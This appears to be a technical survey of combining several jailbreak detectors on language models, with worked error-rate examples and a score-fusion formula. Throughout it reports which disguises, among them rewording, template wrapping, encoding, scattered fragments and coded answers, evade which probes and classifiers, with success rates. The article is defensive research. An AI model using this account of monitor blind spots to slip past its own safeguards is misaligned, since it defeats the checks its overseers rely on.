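# How to fuse safety scores from different views of a language model, and when fusion beats a single detector

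## What it means to fuse safety scores from different views of a model

Score fusion combines the scores from several detectors into one number and bases a decision on it. Engineers developed the method for networks of surveillance sensors and for systems that identify people by face, fingerprint or voice. Developers of language models now use it to recognise requests for harmful help, including disguised ones.

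A disguised request of this kind is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training and get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Some jailbreaks reword the request, and others bury it in harmless-looking material, so a detector that reads only the prompt may give it a low score. A detector that reads only the answer can likewise miss a harmful answer written in coded language. A view is a representation or stage of the model's processing where a developer can attach a detector. Fusion helps when one detector catches attacks that another misses, a property called complementarity.

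Most of the evidence on language models comes from two systems. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReFuse, which fuses a score from the prompt with a score from the response positions of a diffusion language model (explained below). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that fuses a small classifier inside the guarded model with a separate language model that reads the text.

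### From a hidden state to a score

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, defines the task as finding a single number s(x) that separates jailbreak prompts x from benign ones. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token position. In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the main test model for ReFuse, each hidden state has 4,096 entries. A fifty-token prompt has fifty of these lists at the final layer, but a simple classifier needs one list of fixed length.

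Mean pooling averages the hidden states at all prompt positions. Hazimeh and colleagues do this at the final layer. Other detectors use only the last token's state. One of them, PIShield, fits a logistic regression to that state at one layer, and *SALLIE* (2026), a study of attacks in text and images, includes it as a baseline. The last token's state can draw on the whole prompt, whereas an average gives every position the same weight and can dilute a short harmful passage in a long prompt.

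To turn the pooled list v into a score, a linear probe first multiplies each entry of v by a weight and adds the products and a constant, z = w·v + b. The result z, called the logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the logit to a number between 0 and 1. For example, logits of −3, 0 and 2 become 0.05, 0.5 and 0.88. The function flattens near the ends, so logits as far apart as 4 and 8 become nearly equal scores, 0.982 and 0.9997. Hazimeh and colleagues fuse sigmoid scores, while Cunningham and colleagues fuse logits.

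Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the language model. ReFuse trained its probes on 1,024 plainly worded harmful requests and 1,024 benign ones. These included no jailbreaks, so the probes can detect jailbreaks only by generalising. On ordinary requests held back from training, the prompt probe for LLaDA-8B-Instruct classified 96.6% correctly and the response probe 96.1%.

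These simple classifiers depend on how the model arranges its hidden states. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared hidden states and attention outputs across all layers of several model families, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, and found that jailbreak and benign prompts form distinguishable patterns. However, a jailbreak prompt can be distinguishable without succeeding. *What Intermediate Layers Know* explicitly does not address whether a jailbreak prompt draws out a harmful answer, and the labels for ReFuse's probes describe the request rather than the model's response.

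### The views, in the order in which they become available

| View | When it first exists | A detector that reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Before the model runs | A filter that flags improbable wording |
| Prompt hidden states | After one pass over the prompt | ReFuse's prompt probe |
| Response states before decoding | After one pass over the prompt and an empty response | ReFuse's response probe |
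| States of generated tokens | Token by token, as the response grows | The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ |
| Response text | As the response grows | An output-only classifier |
| Whole exchange | As the response grows, with the prompt alongside | An exchange classifier |

Scores from the first two rows are prompt-side signals, and scores from response positions are response-side signals, even if no response text exists yet. Anyone who can see the text can run a text detector, but a probe needs access to the model's internals, so in practice the company or laboratory hosting the model has to run the probe.

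The later views overlap more than the table suggests. An exchange classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then reads the response in batches of tokens, always together with the prompt. The hidden state of a generated token also depends on everything before it, so a probe on those states has indirect access to the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore class their probe as an exchange classifier, although it reads no text. An output-only classifier, however, has no access to the prompt, and red-teamers (people hired to break the safeguards) exploited this in Anthropic's earlier system with answers that made sense only alongside the question.

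Only certain models have response states before decoding. Most language models generate text from left to right. After reading the prompt, such a model has a hidden state from which it predicts the next token, but it has no state for the fiftieth token of the answer until it has written the first forty-nine, so a response-side detector has to wait for the response.

A masked diffusion language model instead starts from the prompt followed by a fixed number of blanks, called masks, one for each position in the future response. At each step, it processes the whole sequence at once, with every position able to influence every other, and fills in some of the masks. The ReFuse experiments used 256 masks and 128 steps. The first pass therefore produces 256 hidden states at response positions that are all still blank. Hazimeh and colleagues average these into one list of numbers and train a second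 linear probe on it. They compute the prompt view in a separate pass without masks.

Blanks can carry information about harm because the model computes the states at masked positions from the prompt. Hazimeh and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that a diffusion model's answer is settled well before the model finishes writing it. A probe trained on the states of one step can do much worse on those of another, and the best results at the blank stage came from training on a mixture of the first sixteen steps. The evidence so far comes from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, its successor LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B.

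### Thresholds and error rates

To turn scores into decisions, the operator sets a threshold and rejects everything that scores at or above it. The ten invented prompts below show how to calculate the usual measures from those decisions. The last column shows how the model behaves if the detector lets the prompt through.

| Prompt | Kind | Score | Model's behaviour if let through |
|---|---|---|---|
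| A | Harmful | 0.97 | Harmful answer |
| B | Harmful | 0.91 | Refusal |
| C | Harmful | 0.74 | Harmful answer |
| D | Benign | 0.63 | Normal answer |
| E | Harmful | 0.46 | Harmful answer |
| F | Benign | 0.31 | Refusal |
| G | Harmful | 0.22 | Refusal |
| H | Benign | 0.12 | Normal answer |
| I | Benign | 0.05 | Normal answer |
| J | Benign | 0.02 | Normal answer |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags A, B, C and D. The true positive rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags, here three of five, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts it flags, here one of five, or 20%. The threshold and these two rates make up the operating point.

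The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that pass the detector and get a harmful answer. E and G both pass, a miss rate of 40%, but the model refuses G on its own, so the ASR is one in five, or 20%. The benign refusal rate (BRR) is the share of benign prompts that either the detector stops or the model refuses. The detector stops D and the model refuses F, so the BRR is 40%.

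Changing the threshold affects these rates differently. At 0.7, the detector no longer flags D but still catches A, B and C, so the false positive rate falls to zero. At 0.2, it catches every harmful prompt, but the false positive rate doubles from 20% to 40%. The BRR stays at 40% because the model would have refused the only newly flagged benign prompt anyway.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the table, the harmful prompt scores higher in 22 of the 25 harmful-benign pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Separation (d) is the distance between the mean harmful and mean benign scores in standard deviations, which here is (0.66 − 0.23)/0.29, or about 1.5. Both measures describe the detector as a whole, but a system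 that may flag only one benign input in a thousand operates at the low-false-positive end of the curve, where two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful inputs.

Research groups count differently, so their published figures are not always directly comparable. Hazimeh and colleagues report a BRR of 0.74% for ReFuse on standard benchmarks. They use a separate model, WildGuard, to judge whether an answer is harmful or a refusal, and their figure includes the model's own refusals. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for their final system, which is the share of real user traffic that the classifiers flagged. That figure is close to a false positive rate if nearly all of the traffic is benign, but it does not measure the same thing as the 0.74%.

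### Fusing features, scores or decisions

Two detectors can be combined at the level of features, scores or decisions. For example, each of the two ReFuse probes takes 4,096 numbers as input. Feature fusion would concatenate the two lists and train one classifier on all 8,192 numbers. In score fusion, each probe reduces its list to one score, and the two scores are combined. In decision fusion, each probe's score is first compared with its own threshold, and the two yes-or-no results are combined. The simplest way to combine them is a hard union, or OR rule, which rejects a request if either result is yes.

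In principle, the best decision uses the probability of each class given all the measurements at once. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) starts from this rule and derives simpler ones as approximations, because the full rule needs joint statistics that are very hard to estimate. *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers* (van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues, 1998) at least partly supports this approach. In its experiments, one classifier trained on all the feature sets made no fewer errors than a combination of separate classifiers. The amount of training data is one likely constraint on a joint classifier. ReFuse's 2,048 examples are already fewer than the weights of a single probe, and a joint probe would have twice as many weights.

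Feature fusion works well inside one model. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long list for their probe, and the probe performed worse with fewer layers. Joining features from two different systems is harder because they may be inaccessible or incompatible, as Jain, Nandakumar and Ross (2005) pointed out for biometrics in *Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems*. They prefer to fuse scores because scores are easy to obtain from almost any detector.

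Fusing only the scores loses any information that a single number leaves out. A score of 0.5 may come from a short, ambiguous question or from a long prompt with one alarming line, and the fusion rule treats both the same. Poh, Bourlai and colleagues (2009), in *Benchmarking Quality-Dependent and Cost-Sensitive Score-Level Multimodal Biometric Fusion Algorithms*, describe the same loss in face and fingerprint matching, where the score doesn't show whether the image was good. They compared 22 fusion systems, and when image quality varied, the best systems took a measure of quality as an extra input.

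Reducing each score to a yes-or-no decision discards far more information. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become a yes, and two scores of 0.49 both become a no, even though two near-misses together may be good grounds for suspicion. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) calculates this loss for four identical, independent sensors, each with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. If the sensors send only decisions and at least two yeses raise the alarm, the system detects 99.95% of targets with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. If each sensor sends its reading, a single number that amounts to a score, and the centre adds the four readings, the system detects 99.98% of targets with a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

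Thomopoulos and colleagues proved that two identical sensors that report only verdicts, at fixed thresholds, cannot beat one of them. If one sensor has a true positive rate of 95% at a false positive rate of 5%, the pair can do no better at that false positive rate. Under the same assumptions, adding the two sensors' readings would raise the true positive rate to about 99.9%. But tightening both thresholds and using an OR rule, which raises an alarm if either sensor does, could reach about 99.2%, so sending only verdicts lowers the true positive rate by less than the theorem suggests. Thomopoulos and colleagues also found that a few extra bits about each sensor's confidence recover most of the loss.

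### Sensor networks and biometrics

The work on sensors arose because distant sensors could not send all their data to a central station. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for combining the yes-or-no decisions of given detectors. In *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools*, Wang, Carrault and colleagues (2016) applied the rule to signs of infection in premature babies and restated it as a weighted sum in which reliable detectors count for more. A yes from a detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate adds log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, while a yes from one with rates of 60% and 40% adds only 0.4. Although the inputs are yes-or-no decisions, the total is a graded score that is compared with a threshold.

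Kittler and colleagues extended the idea to classifiers that each have their own representation of the same object and output probabilities instead of votes. They were motivated by design studies in which the best classifier and the others often failed on different cases, so using only the best one discarded information. In their experiments, one of which checked people's identity by frontal face, profile and voice, simply adding the probabilities worked best.

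The practical lessons came from biometrics, where different matchers produce scores on different scales. Jain and colleagues found, with 100 users, that converting the scores to a common scale before adding them improved recognition. Fusion can also help when the individual systems are already strong. In *Large Scale Evaluation of Multimodal Biometric Authentication Using State-of-the-Art Systems*, Snelick, Uludag and colleagues (2005) combined highly accurate commercial face and fingerprint systems on a relatively large population and still got significant gains over either alone.

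Chair and Varshney's rule assumes that the detectors' verdicts are statistically independent, and *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extended it to correlated verdicts. Independence is harder to defend for language models. A face and a fingerprint are captured by separate sensors, but a prompt probe and a response probe read the same network processing the same prompt. If a harmful prompt is disguised so that it leaves little trace of harm in that network, the two scores can both fall.

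## Which attacks each view catches and which it misses

Hazimeh and colleagues tested each ReFuse probe alone, as well as the fused detector, on the same attacks. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the prompt and response probes mostly miss different attacks. DIJA, an attack built for diffusion models, succeeds 63.43% of the time against the prompt probe but only 6.29% of the time against the response probe. PAIR, which disguises a request by rewording it, succeeds 1.67% of the time against the prompt probe and 30.00% of the time against the response probe. On Dream-7B, however, the ReNeLLM attack gets past both probes.

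### ReFuse's probes, attack by attack

Hazimeh and colleagues used 80% of their 2,048 labelled requests to train the probes, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The harmful half of the requests came from the plainly worded part of WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and benign prompts. The benign half came equally from WildJailbreak and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

The test set held a tenth of the 2,048 requests, about 205, so the test accuracies of 96.6% and 96.1% differ by a single request. The two views work equally well on plain wording and differ only on disguised requests. The attack tests used one set of plain requests and eight sets of jailbreaks, most of them built from requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaDA-8B-Instruct.

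| Test set | What it hides | No detector | Prompt probe | Response probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Nothing | 13.89% | 1.11% | 1.67% |
| PastTense | Present intent | 50.29% | 8.57% | 3.43% |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial part | Intent | 33.33% | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| PAIR | Intent | 100.00% | 1.67% | 30.00% |
| ReNeLLM | The request, inside harmless-looking material | 100.00% | 23.33% | 39.44% |
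| DIJA | The request's normal structure | 97.14% | 63.43% | 6.29% |
| PAD | Little; it interferes with decoding | 67.22% | 1.67% | 12.78% |
| DIA-I | The request, inside a longer dialogue | 96.09% | 0.00% | 2.79% |
| Prefill | Little; it pushes the model to comply | 11.67% | 0.56% | 1.11% |

These figures also depend on the model's own refusals. Without a detector, LLaDA-8B-Instruct gives a harmful answer to only 13.89% of the plain requests, so the first row is weak evidence about either probe. Nearly every PAIR, ReNeLLM and DIJA attempt succeeds against the undefended model, so the remaining ASR on those attacks is close to the probe's miss rate.

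The prompt and response probes have similar averages over the nine sets, at 11.27% and 11.58%. DIJA accounts for more than half of the prompt probe's average, while the response probe's failures are spread over PAIR, ReNeLLM and, to a lesser extent, PAD.

Hazimeh and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Judging from their percentages, each set appears to have about 175 to 180 prompts, which is enough to establish the large differences. For DIJA, the 95% interval is about 56% to 70% for the prompt probe and about 4% to 11% for the response probe. The difference on plain HarmBench requests is only one prompt.

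DIJA prompts have an unusual structure, and the benign test sets contain no prompts with that structure. The response probe's high scores on DIJA may therefore reflect the format as well as the harm. The same doubt applies to the prompt probe's perfect result on DIA-I, because the benign sets contain no long dialogues.

The same pattern appears on LLaDA-1.5. DIJA succeeds 73.14% of the time against the prompt probe and 8.57% against the response probe, while PAIR succeeds 0.56% of the time against the prompt probe and 33.33% against the response probe. This is weak confirmation, since LLaDA-1.5 is the same model after one more round of training.

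Dream-7B is a more independent test, and its response probe does much worse. The probe barely lowers the success rate of DIA-I, from 54.44% with no detector to 53.33%, or of PAD, from 39.44% to 37.78%. It still does better than the prompt probe on DIJA, which succeeds 44.00% of the time against the response probe and 79.43% against the prompt probe.

ReNeLLM on Dream-7B is the clearest case of a shared failure. Every attempt succeeds against the response probe, and 88.89% succeed against the prompt probe. Rejecting a prompt when either probe flags it still lets 88.89% through, so the response probe adds nothing. Yet Dream-7B's probes had the best test accuracies of the three models, 99.0% for the prompt and 98.1% for the response, so accuracy on plain requests evidently can't be used to predict this kind of failure.

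How well the response view works also depends on how many masks the operator reserves for the answer. The usual number is 256. Against LLaDA-8B-Instruct's response probe, DIJA succeeds 1.14% of the time with 64 masks and 12.00% with 512. Over the same range, PAIR's success rate rises from 11.11% to 31.11% and ReNeLLM's from 19.44% to 38.89%. Averaging over more masks may dilute the signal, much as a long prompt dilutes a short harmful passage. DIJA's success rate against the prompt probe stays between 63% and 67%, as expected, because the model computes that probe's score without any masks.

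### Where the two scores disagree

Hazimeh and colleagues subtracted the prompt score from the response score for each harmful prompt, because a miss rate does not measure how much the two scores differ. A response score of 0.95 and a prompt score of 0.10 give a difference of +0.85, and reversing the scores gives −0.85.

For plain HarmBench requests, the differences between the two probes' scores cluster around zero. PAIR has a tail of negative differences, from prompts that the prompt probe scores much higher, and DIJA's differences are mostly positive. ReNeLLM's differences spread in both directions, so neither probe is consistently better even within that attack.

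A near-zero difference between the two probes' scores can mean that both catch the prompt (0.98 and 0.97) or that both miss it (0.03 and 0.02). To separate these cases, Hazimeh and colleagues also sorted the harmful prompts by whether both probes, only one, or neither flagged them. The response probe catches many DIJA prompts that the prompt probe misses, and a smaller group of such prompts on ReNeLLM. On plain requests and PAIR, the prompt probe accounts for most of the detections.

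### Whether the response probe detects harm or a coming refusal

A probe on blank response positions might score a request highly because the model is about to refuse it. Such a probe would add little protection, since it would flag requests the model already refuses and pass those it answers. Hazimeh and colleagues tested for this by grouping the response probe's scores by the kind of request and by how the model responded.

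| Request and outcome | Number | Mean score | Median | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, answered | 698 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Benign, refused | 22 | 0.262 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.917 |
| Harmful, refused | 710 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Harmful, answered | 1,575 | 0.811 | 0.998 | 0.061 | 1.000 |

The probe's score depends mostly on whether a request is harmful. The median score was 0.008 for benign requests that the model refused and 0.998 for harmful requests that it answered. If the probe detected refusals, the refused requests would have scored high and the answered ones low.

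That may not be the whole explanation. A tenth of the refused benign requests score 0.917 or more, and Hazimeh and colleagues conclude that information about refusal contributes in some cases. But there are only 22 refused benign requests, and they probably all come from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process. The undefended LLaDA-8B-Instruct refuses 12.22% of the 180 XSTest prompts, which is 22, and none in the other benign sets. The high scores could therefore come from alarming words as easily as from a coming refusal.

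Alarming words seem to affect the response probe more than the prompt probe. Used alone, the response probe raises the benign refusal rate on XSTest to 20.00%, while the prompt probe leaves it at 12.22%.

The last row of the table shows the attacks that matter most, the harmful requests that the model answered. A tenth of them score 0.061 or less, far below any plausible threshold. Their mean score is also lower than that of the harmful requests the model refused, possibly because the successful jailbreaks are the best disguised.

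### Harmful requests and harmful answers

The same table shows a confusion about whether a response-side detector detects harmful requests or harmful answers. A label can describe either one, and the two labels differ when the model refuses a harmful request, because the answer is then harmless.

ReFuse's response probe gives these cases its highest scores, with a mean of 0.948, although a detector of harmful answers should score them low. Hazimeh and colleagues trained the probe on request labels, so it estimates whether the request is harmful even though it reads response positions.

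This is the right target for an operator who wants to refuse harmful requests before any text appears, but it can mislead an evaluation. A detector that flags a request the model would have refused anyway gains a true positive without lowering the ASR. Most detections on the plain HarmBench requests are of this kind, since the undefended model gives a harmful answer to only about one in seven of them.

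The opposite error arises when the prompt gives no sign of harm but the answer is harmful. A label on the prompt can't record this case unless the labeller already knows how the model will answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore label the whole exchange. But a detector that scores the response token by token then has only one label for the entire exchange, even though the opening tokens of a harmful exchange may be harmless. They designed their probe's training so that it can confidently score such an opening as harmless and change the score later.

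### Why detectors on the prompt miss disguised requests

A disguise could remove every trace of harm from the prompt's hidden states, or leave a trace where the detector does not read it. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examined the second possibility in three left-to-right models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. Its probes follow the design of the existing SafeSwitch system and read only the hidden state of the prompt's final token. Their training data contained plainly harmful and benign prompts but no jailbreaks.

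Doda then tested the probes on harmful requests that were not in their training data, presenting each request first as written and then inside a jailbreak template. Because the request stays the same, the drop in detection measures the effect of the template.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests, wrapped | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
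| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A lower threshold would catch some of the wrapped requests the probes miss, but it would also flag more of the harmless XSTest prompts, and the probes already flag between a quarter and a third of those. More capacity does not solve the problem either. Each probe first compresses the hidden state into 64 numbers, and widening this to 1,024 raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

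The probe may miss these jailbreaks because their hidden states differ from those of benign prompts almost entirely in ways it ignores. A probe responds only to differences along the directions its weights pick out. Doda computed the average difference between the missed jailbreaks and ordinary benign prompts at the final token, and found that between 2.4% and 3.5% of its squared length lay along those directions.

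Doda also ran the same probes at every earlier position in the prompt. Where the original request could be located inside the wrapping, the probe's highest score within the request averaged 0.998 on Llama, compared with 0.174 at the final token. The other two models had similar scores. These results cover only the 35% to 55% of missed prompts in which the search located the request.

A single high score at an earlier position is also almost no evidence of harm. When Doda used the highest score anywhere in the prompt as the detector, the detector flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 for both the harmless XSTest prompts and the embedded harmful requests.

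The sequence of states is more informative. Doda reduced each token's state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, one to plainly harmful prompts and one to benign prompts. The score of a prompt with states z and length T is the difference between the two log-likelihoods per token:

s(z) = [log p_harm(z) − log p_benign(z)] / T

With a threshold chosen only on the plain training prompts, this score flags between 97.0% and 98.1% of the jailbreaks and between 6.0% and 15.0% of XSTest. It catches 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the final-token probe missed on Llama and 310 of 328 on OLMo3. This suggests that information about harm, or at least about jailbreaks, remains in the prompt's states after it has faded from the final token's state. Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same templates, so the score may partly respond to the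 templates rather than to harm.

ReFuse's prompt probe averages over all positions, so it does not depend on the last token. But in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues compared the two methods on disguised sexual and violent prompts and found that averaging was 33.2% accurate, about 60 percentage points below using the last token. Guessing would be about 50% accurate, so dilution of the signal alone probably does not explain the result.

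ReFuse also uses a diffusion model, in which every position can draw on the entire prompt. This may be why averaging works better for it. In a left-to-right model, only the last position can draw on the entire prompt, so averaging mixes its complete summary with incomplete ones from earlier positions.

### Layers as separate views

Liu and colleagues set out mainly to compare layers. Their detector, Sentinel, treats the layers of one model as separate views of the same prompt. They used seven open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a small neural network on the last token's state and tested it on harmful prompts with 16 kinds of harmless-sounding framing.

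Whether a probe detected the request depended on the framing and on the probe's layer. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, when the framing came before the request, probes on the early layers still detected the request but probes on deeper layers missed it. Framing placed after the request mainly affected the middle layers. No single layer in any model was enough to detect the request under every framing. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

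To choose complementary layers, Liu and colleagues listed each layer's average score under every framing. They then went through the layers from most to least accurate, adding a layer only if its list differed enough from those of the layers already chosen. This produced five to eight layers per model, such as layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring layers were largely redundant. Sentinel then joins the hidden states of the chosen layers and trains one classifier on them, so it fuses features rather than scores.

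Sentinel's average accuracy over four collections of harmful text is between 90.5% and 93.7%, but its training data make this result hard to interpret. The harmful examples were 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images, and the benign examples 1,000 generated sentences about the pleasures of home life. A classifier can separate the two sets by topic without learning anything general about harm.

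The results on the most varied of the four collections support this concern. Accuracy there is about 84%, but AUROC is only 0.60 to 0.78, depending on the model. About 84% of the texts are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would reach the same accuracy, and on Qwen3-4B Sentinel flags 99.96% of the harmful texts. The evidence that layers have different blind spots is stronger than the evidence that Sentinel detects harm in general.

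In the study, framing reduced the models' refusals by 41%, while the performance of probes on the middle layers fell by only 6%. A model can thus comply with a harmful request while still carrying a detectable trace of it, so a probe is useful when the model fails to refuse.

### What becomes visible once the model responds

Some disguises stop working once the model begins to write, because a useful answer has to contain what the prompt concealed. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as masking and unmasking. The paper compares the hidden states of four left-to-right models with two reference regions, one fitted to benign instructions and one to openly malicious instructions.

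Each region has a centre and a spread. The risk score of a state is its distance from the benign centre minus its distance from the malicious centre, with both distances adjusted for the spread. A rising score means the state is moving away from ordinary instructions and towards malicious ones.

At the end of the prompt, the states of jailbreaks often overlap with the benign region. As the model answers, their average score drifts towards the malicious region, while the states of benign answers stay where they are. The drift begins almost at once on Vicuna-7B, but on Llama-2-7B the states remain on the safe side for more than 37 tokens. The plots include only jailbreaks that drew out harmful replies, so they don't show what happens when a jailbreak fails.

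Monitoring the states during generation can catch some encoded requests that a prompt filter misses. In the same experiments, a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, read only the prompts. On an attack that encodes the request, this filter did not change the ASR on any of the four models, which stayed at 16%, 20%, 41% and 39%. TrajGuard, which follows the states during generation, reduced these figures to 10%, 14%, 19% and 13%. A model has to recover the meaning of an encoded request to answer it, and according to Liu and colleagues this makes the harm detectable in the states.

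The improvement comes only partly from the hidden states. When the risk score stays high for three consecutive tokens, TrajGuard pauses and has a language model read the prompt and the partial answer. Without this second check, the false positive rate on benign prompts is 18.4 percentage points higher than the undefended model's. With it, the difference is 1.0 point. The hidden states of many harmless conversations evidently drift in the same direction as those of attacks.

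Waiting for the response can also let part of a harmful answer reach the user. TrajGuard stops most attacks within about 18 to 33 tokens, but an attack that builds an elaborate fictional setting takes 86 on average. ReFuse avoids this delay, but at the blank stage the model has not yet written anything that could reveal a disguised request. This may explain why PAIR and ReNeLLM often get past its response probe.

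### Why a detector that reads only the answer misses harm

A harmful answer can look harmless when read without its prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through a larger body of innocuous material, so the prompt classifier did not flag it. Others made the model answer in substitutions or metaphors, which the answer classifier missed because it had no access to the prompt.

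These disguises also make a model reason less well. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The researchers were more worried by the difference between the attacks than reassured by the lost accuracy, because the difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

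An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, so it catches attacks that are missed when either is read alone. It also helps against requests split into scattered fragments, because the model often reassembles the fragments when it starts to respond. Cunningham and colleagues did this without special training, by running a classifier they had trained on prompts on the exchange as it grew.

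The comparison of the two arrangements used paid attackers. Each looked for a single strategy that would draw out detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. Both arrangements used thresholds that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real user conversations.

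| | Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Strategies that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Hours to find such a strategy | 27 on average | 100 |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. If both systems had the same underlying rate and discoveries were independent, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. The longer search for a strategy that worked on all eight questions also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to attack, but this is a single case.

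The systems also guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the earlier pair. Cunningham and colleagues consider this difference minor because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read the answers, which made it about 50% more expensive, so some of its advantage may come from its size rather than its access to the prompt. The coded answers are stronger evidence for reading the prompt and answer together, because an answer-only classifier of any size cannot interpret them.

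### The views side by side

The evidence in the table comes from different models and attacks, so it shows which attacks each view can miss but can't be used to rank the views.

| View | What a detector reads there | What can escape it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The user's wording | Encoded or scattered requests | A prompt filter left the ASR of an encoding attack unchanged on four models (Liu and colleagues, *TrajGuard*) |
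| Final prompt token | One state at the end of the prompt | Requests inside a jailbreak template | Detection on OLMo3 fell from 95.0% to 63.6% (Doda) |
| Average of prompt states | All prompt positions at the final layer | DIJA, and ReNeLLM on Dream-7B | ASR of 63.43% on LLaDA-8B-Instruct and 88.89% on Dream-7B (Hazimeh and colleagues) |
| A single layer | The last token's state at one depth | Framing that affects that depth | No layer detected requests under all 16 framings (Liu and colleagues, Sentinel) |
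| Blank response states | Response positions before decoding | PAIR and ReNeLLM | ASR of 30.00% and 39.44% on LLaDA-8B-Instruct (Hazimeh and colleagues) |
| States of generated tokens | The answer as it develops | Harm that emerges late | One attack ran for 86 tokens on average before detection (Liu and colleagues, *TrajGuard*) |
| Response text alone | The answer without its prompt | Coded answers that depend on the prompt | Successful attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues) |
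| Whole exchange | The prompt and the answer together | Rare strategies that took long to find | 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries (Cunningham and colleagues) |

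## Predicting whether a second view will help

Adding a second detector that catches harmful inputs the first one misses does not always help, because it also adds false alarms. An operator can make a first estimate of the benefit from how well each detector separates harmful from benign inputs and how strongly their scores correlate on benign inputs. Fusion should help a lot when both detectors are strong and their scores are weakly correlated. A weak detector that mostly repeats a strong one should add almost nothing, and giving the two equal weight can make the result worse than using the strong one alone.

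### The separation formula

The operator first puts both scores on a common scale by subtracting each detector's mean score on benign inputs and dividing by its standard deviation on those inputs. The standardized scores, z1 and z2, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on benign inputs. Each detector's mean standardized score on harmful inputs is its separation, d1 or d2. The operator also computes the correlation ρ between the two scores on benign inputs.

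A weighted sum w1z1 + w2z2 has the separation

d = (w1d1 + w2d2) / √(w1² + w2² + 2ρw1w2)

The numerator is the distance between the fused score's mean on harmful inputs and its mean on benign inputs, and the denominator is its spread on benign inputs. A high correlation between the two scores widens that spread, because they then tend to be too high or too low on the same benign inputs.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove which weights make d as large as possible. A short way to reach their result is to split z2 into a part that z1 already predicts and a remainder. On benign inputs, the best linear prediction of z2 from z1 is ρz1. The remainder, z2 − ρz1, is uncorrelated with z1 and has a variance of 1 − ρ². On harmful inputs it averages d2 − ρd1, so its own separation is (d2 − ρd1)/√(1 − ρ²). The best combination of two uncorrelated scores weights each by its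 separation once both have unit variance, and its squared separation is the sum of theirs. Therefore

d² = d1² + (d2 − ρd1)² / (1 − ρ²)

The last term is the gain from the second detector. It is never negative, and it is zero when d2 = ρd1, which is the separation z2 would have if it were only a copy of z1 with random noise added. The optimal weights are proportional to d1 − ρd2 for z1 and d2 − ρd1 for z2.

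An operator with too little data to estimate these weights might simply add the two standardized scores. The separation is then

d = (d1 + d2) / √(2(1 + ρ))

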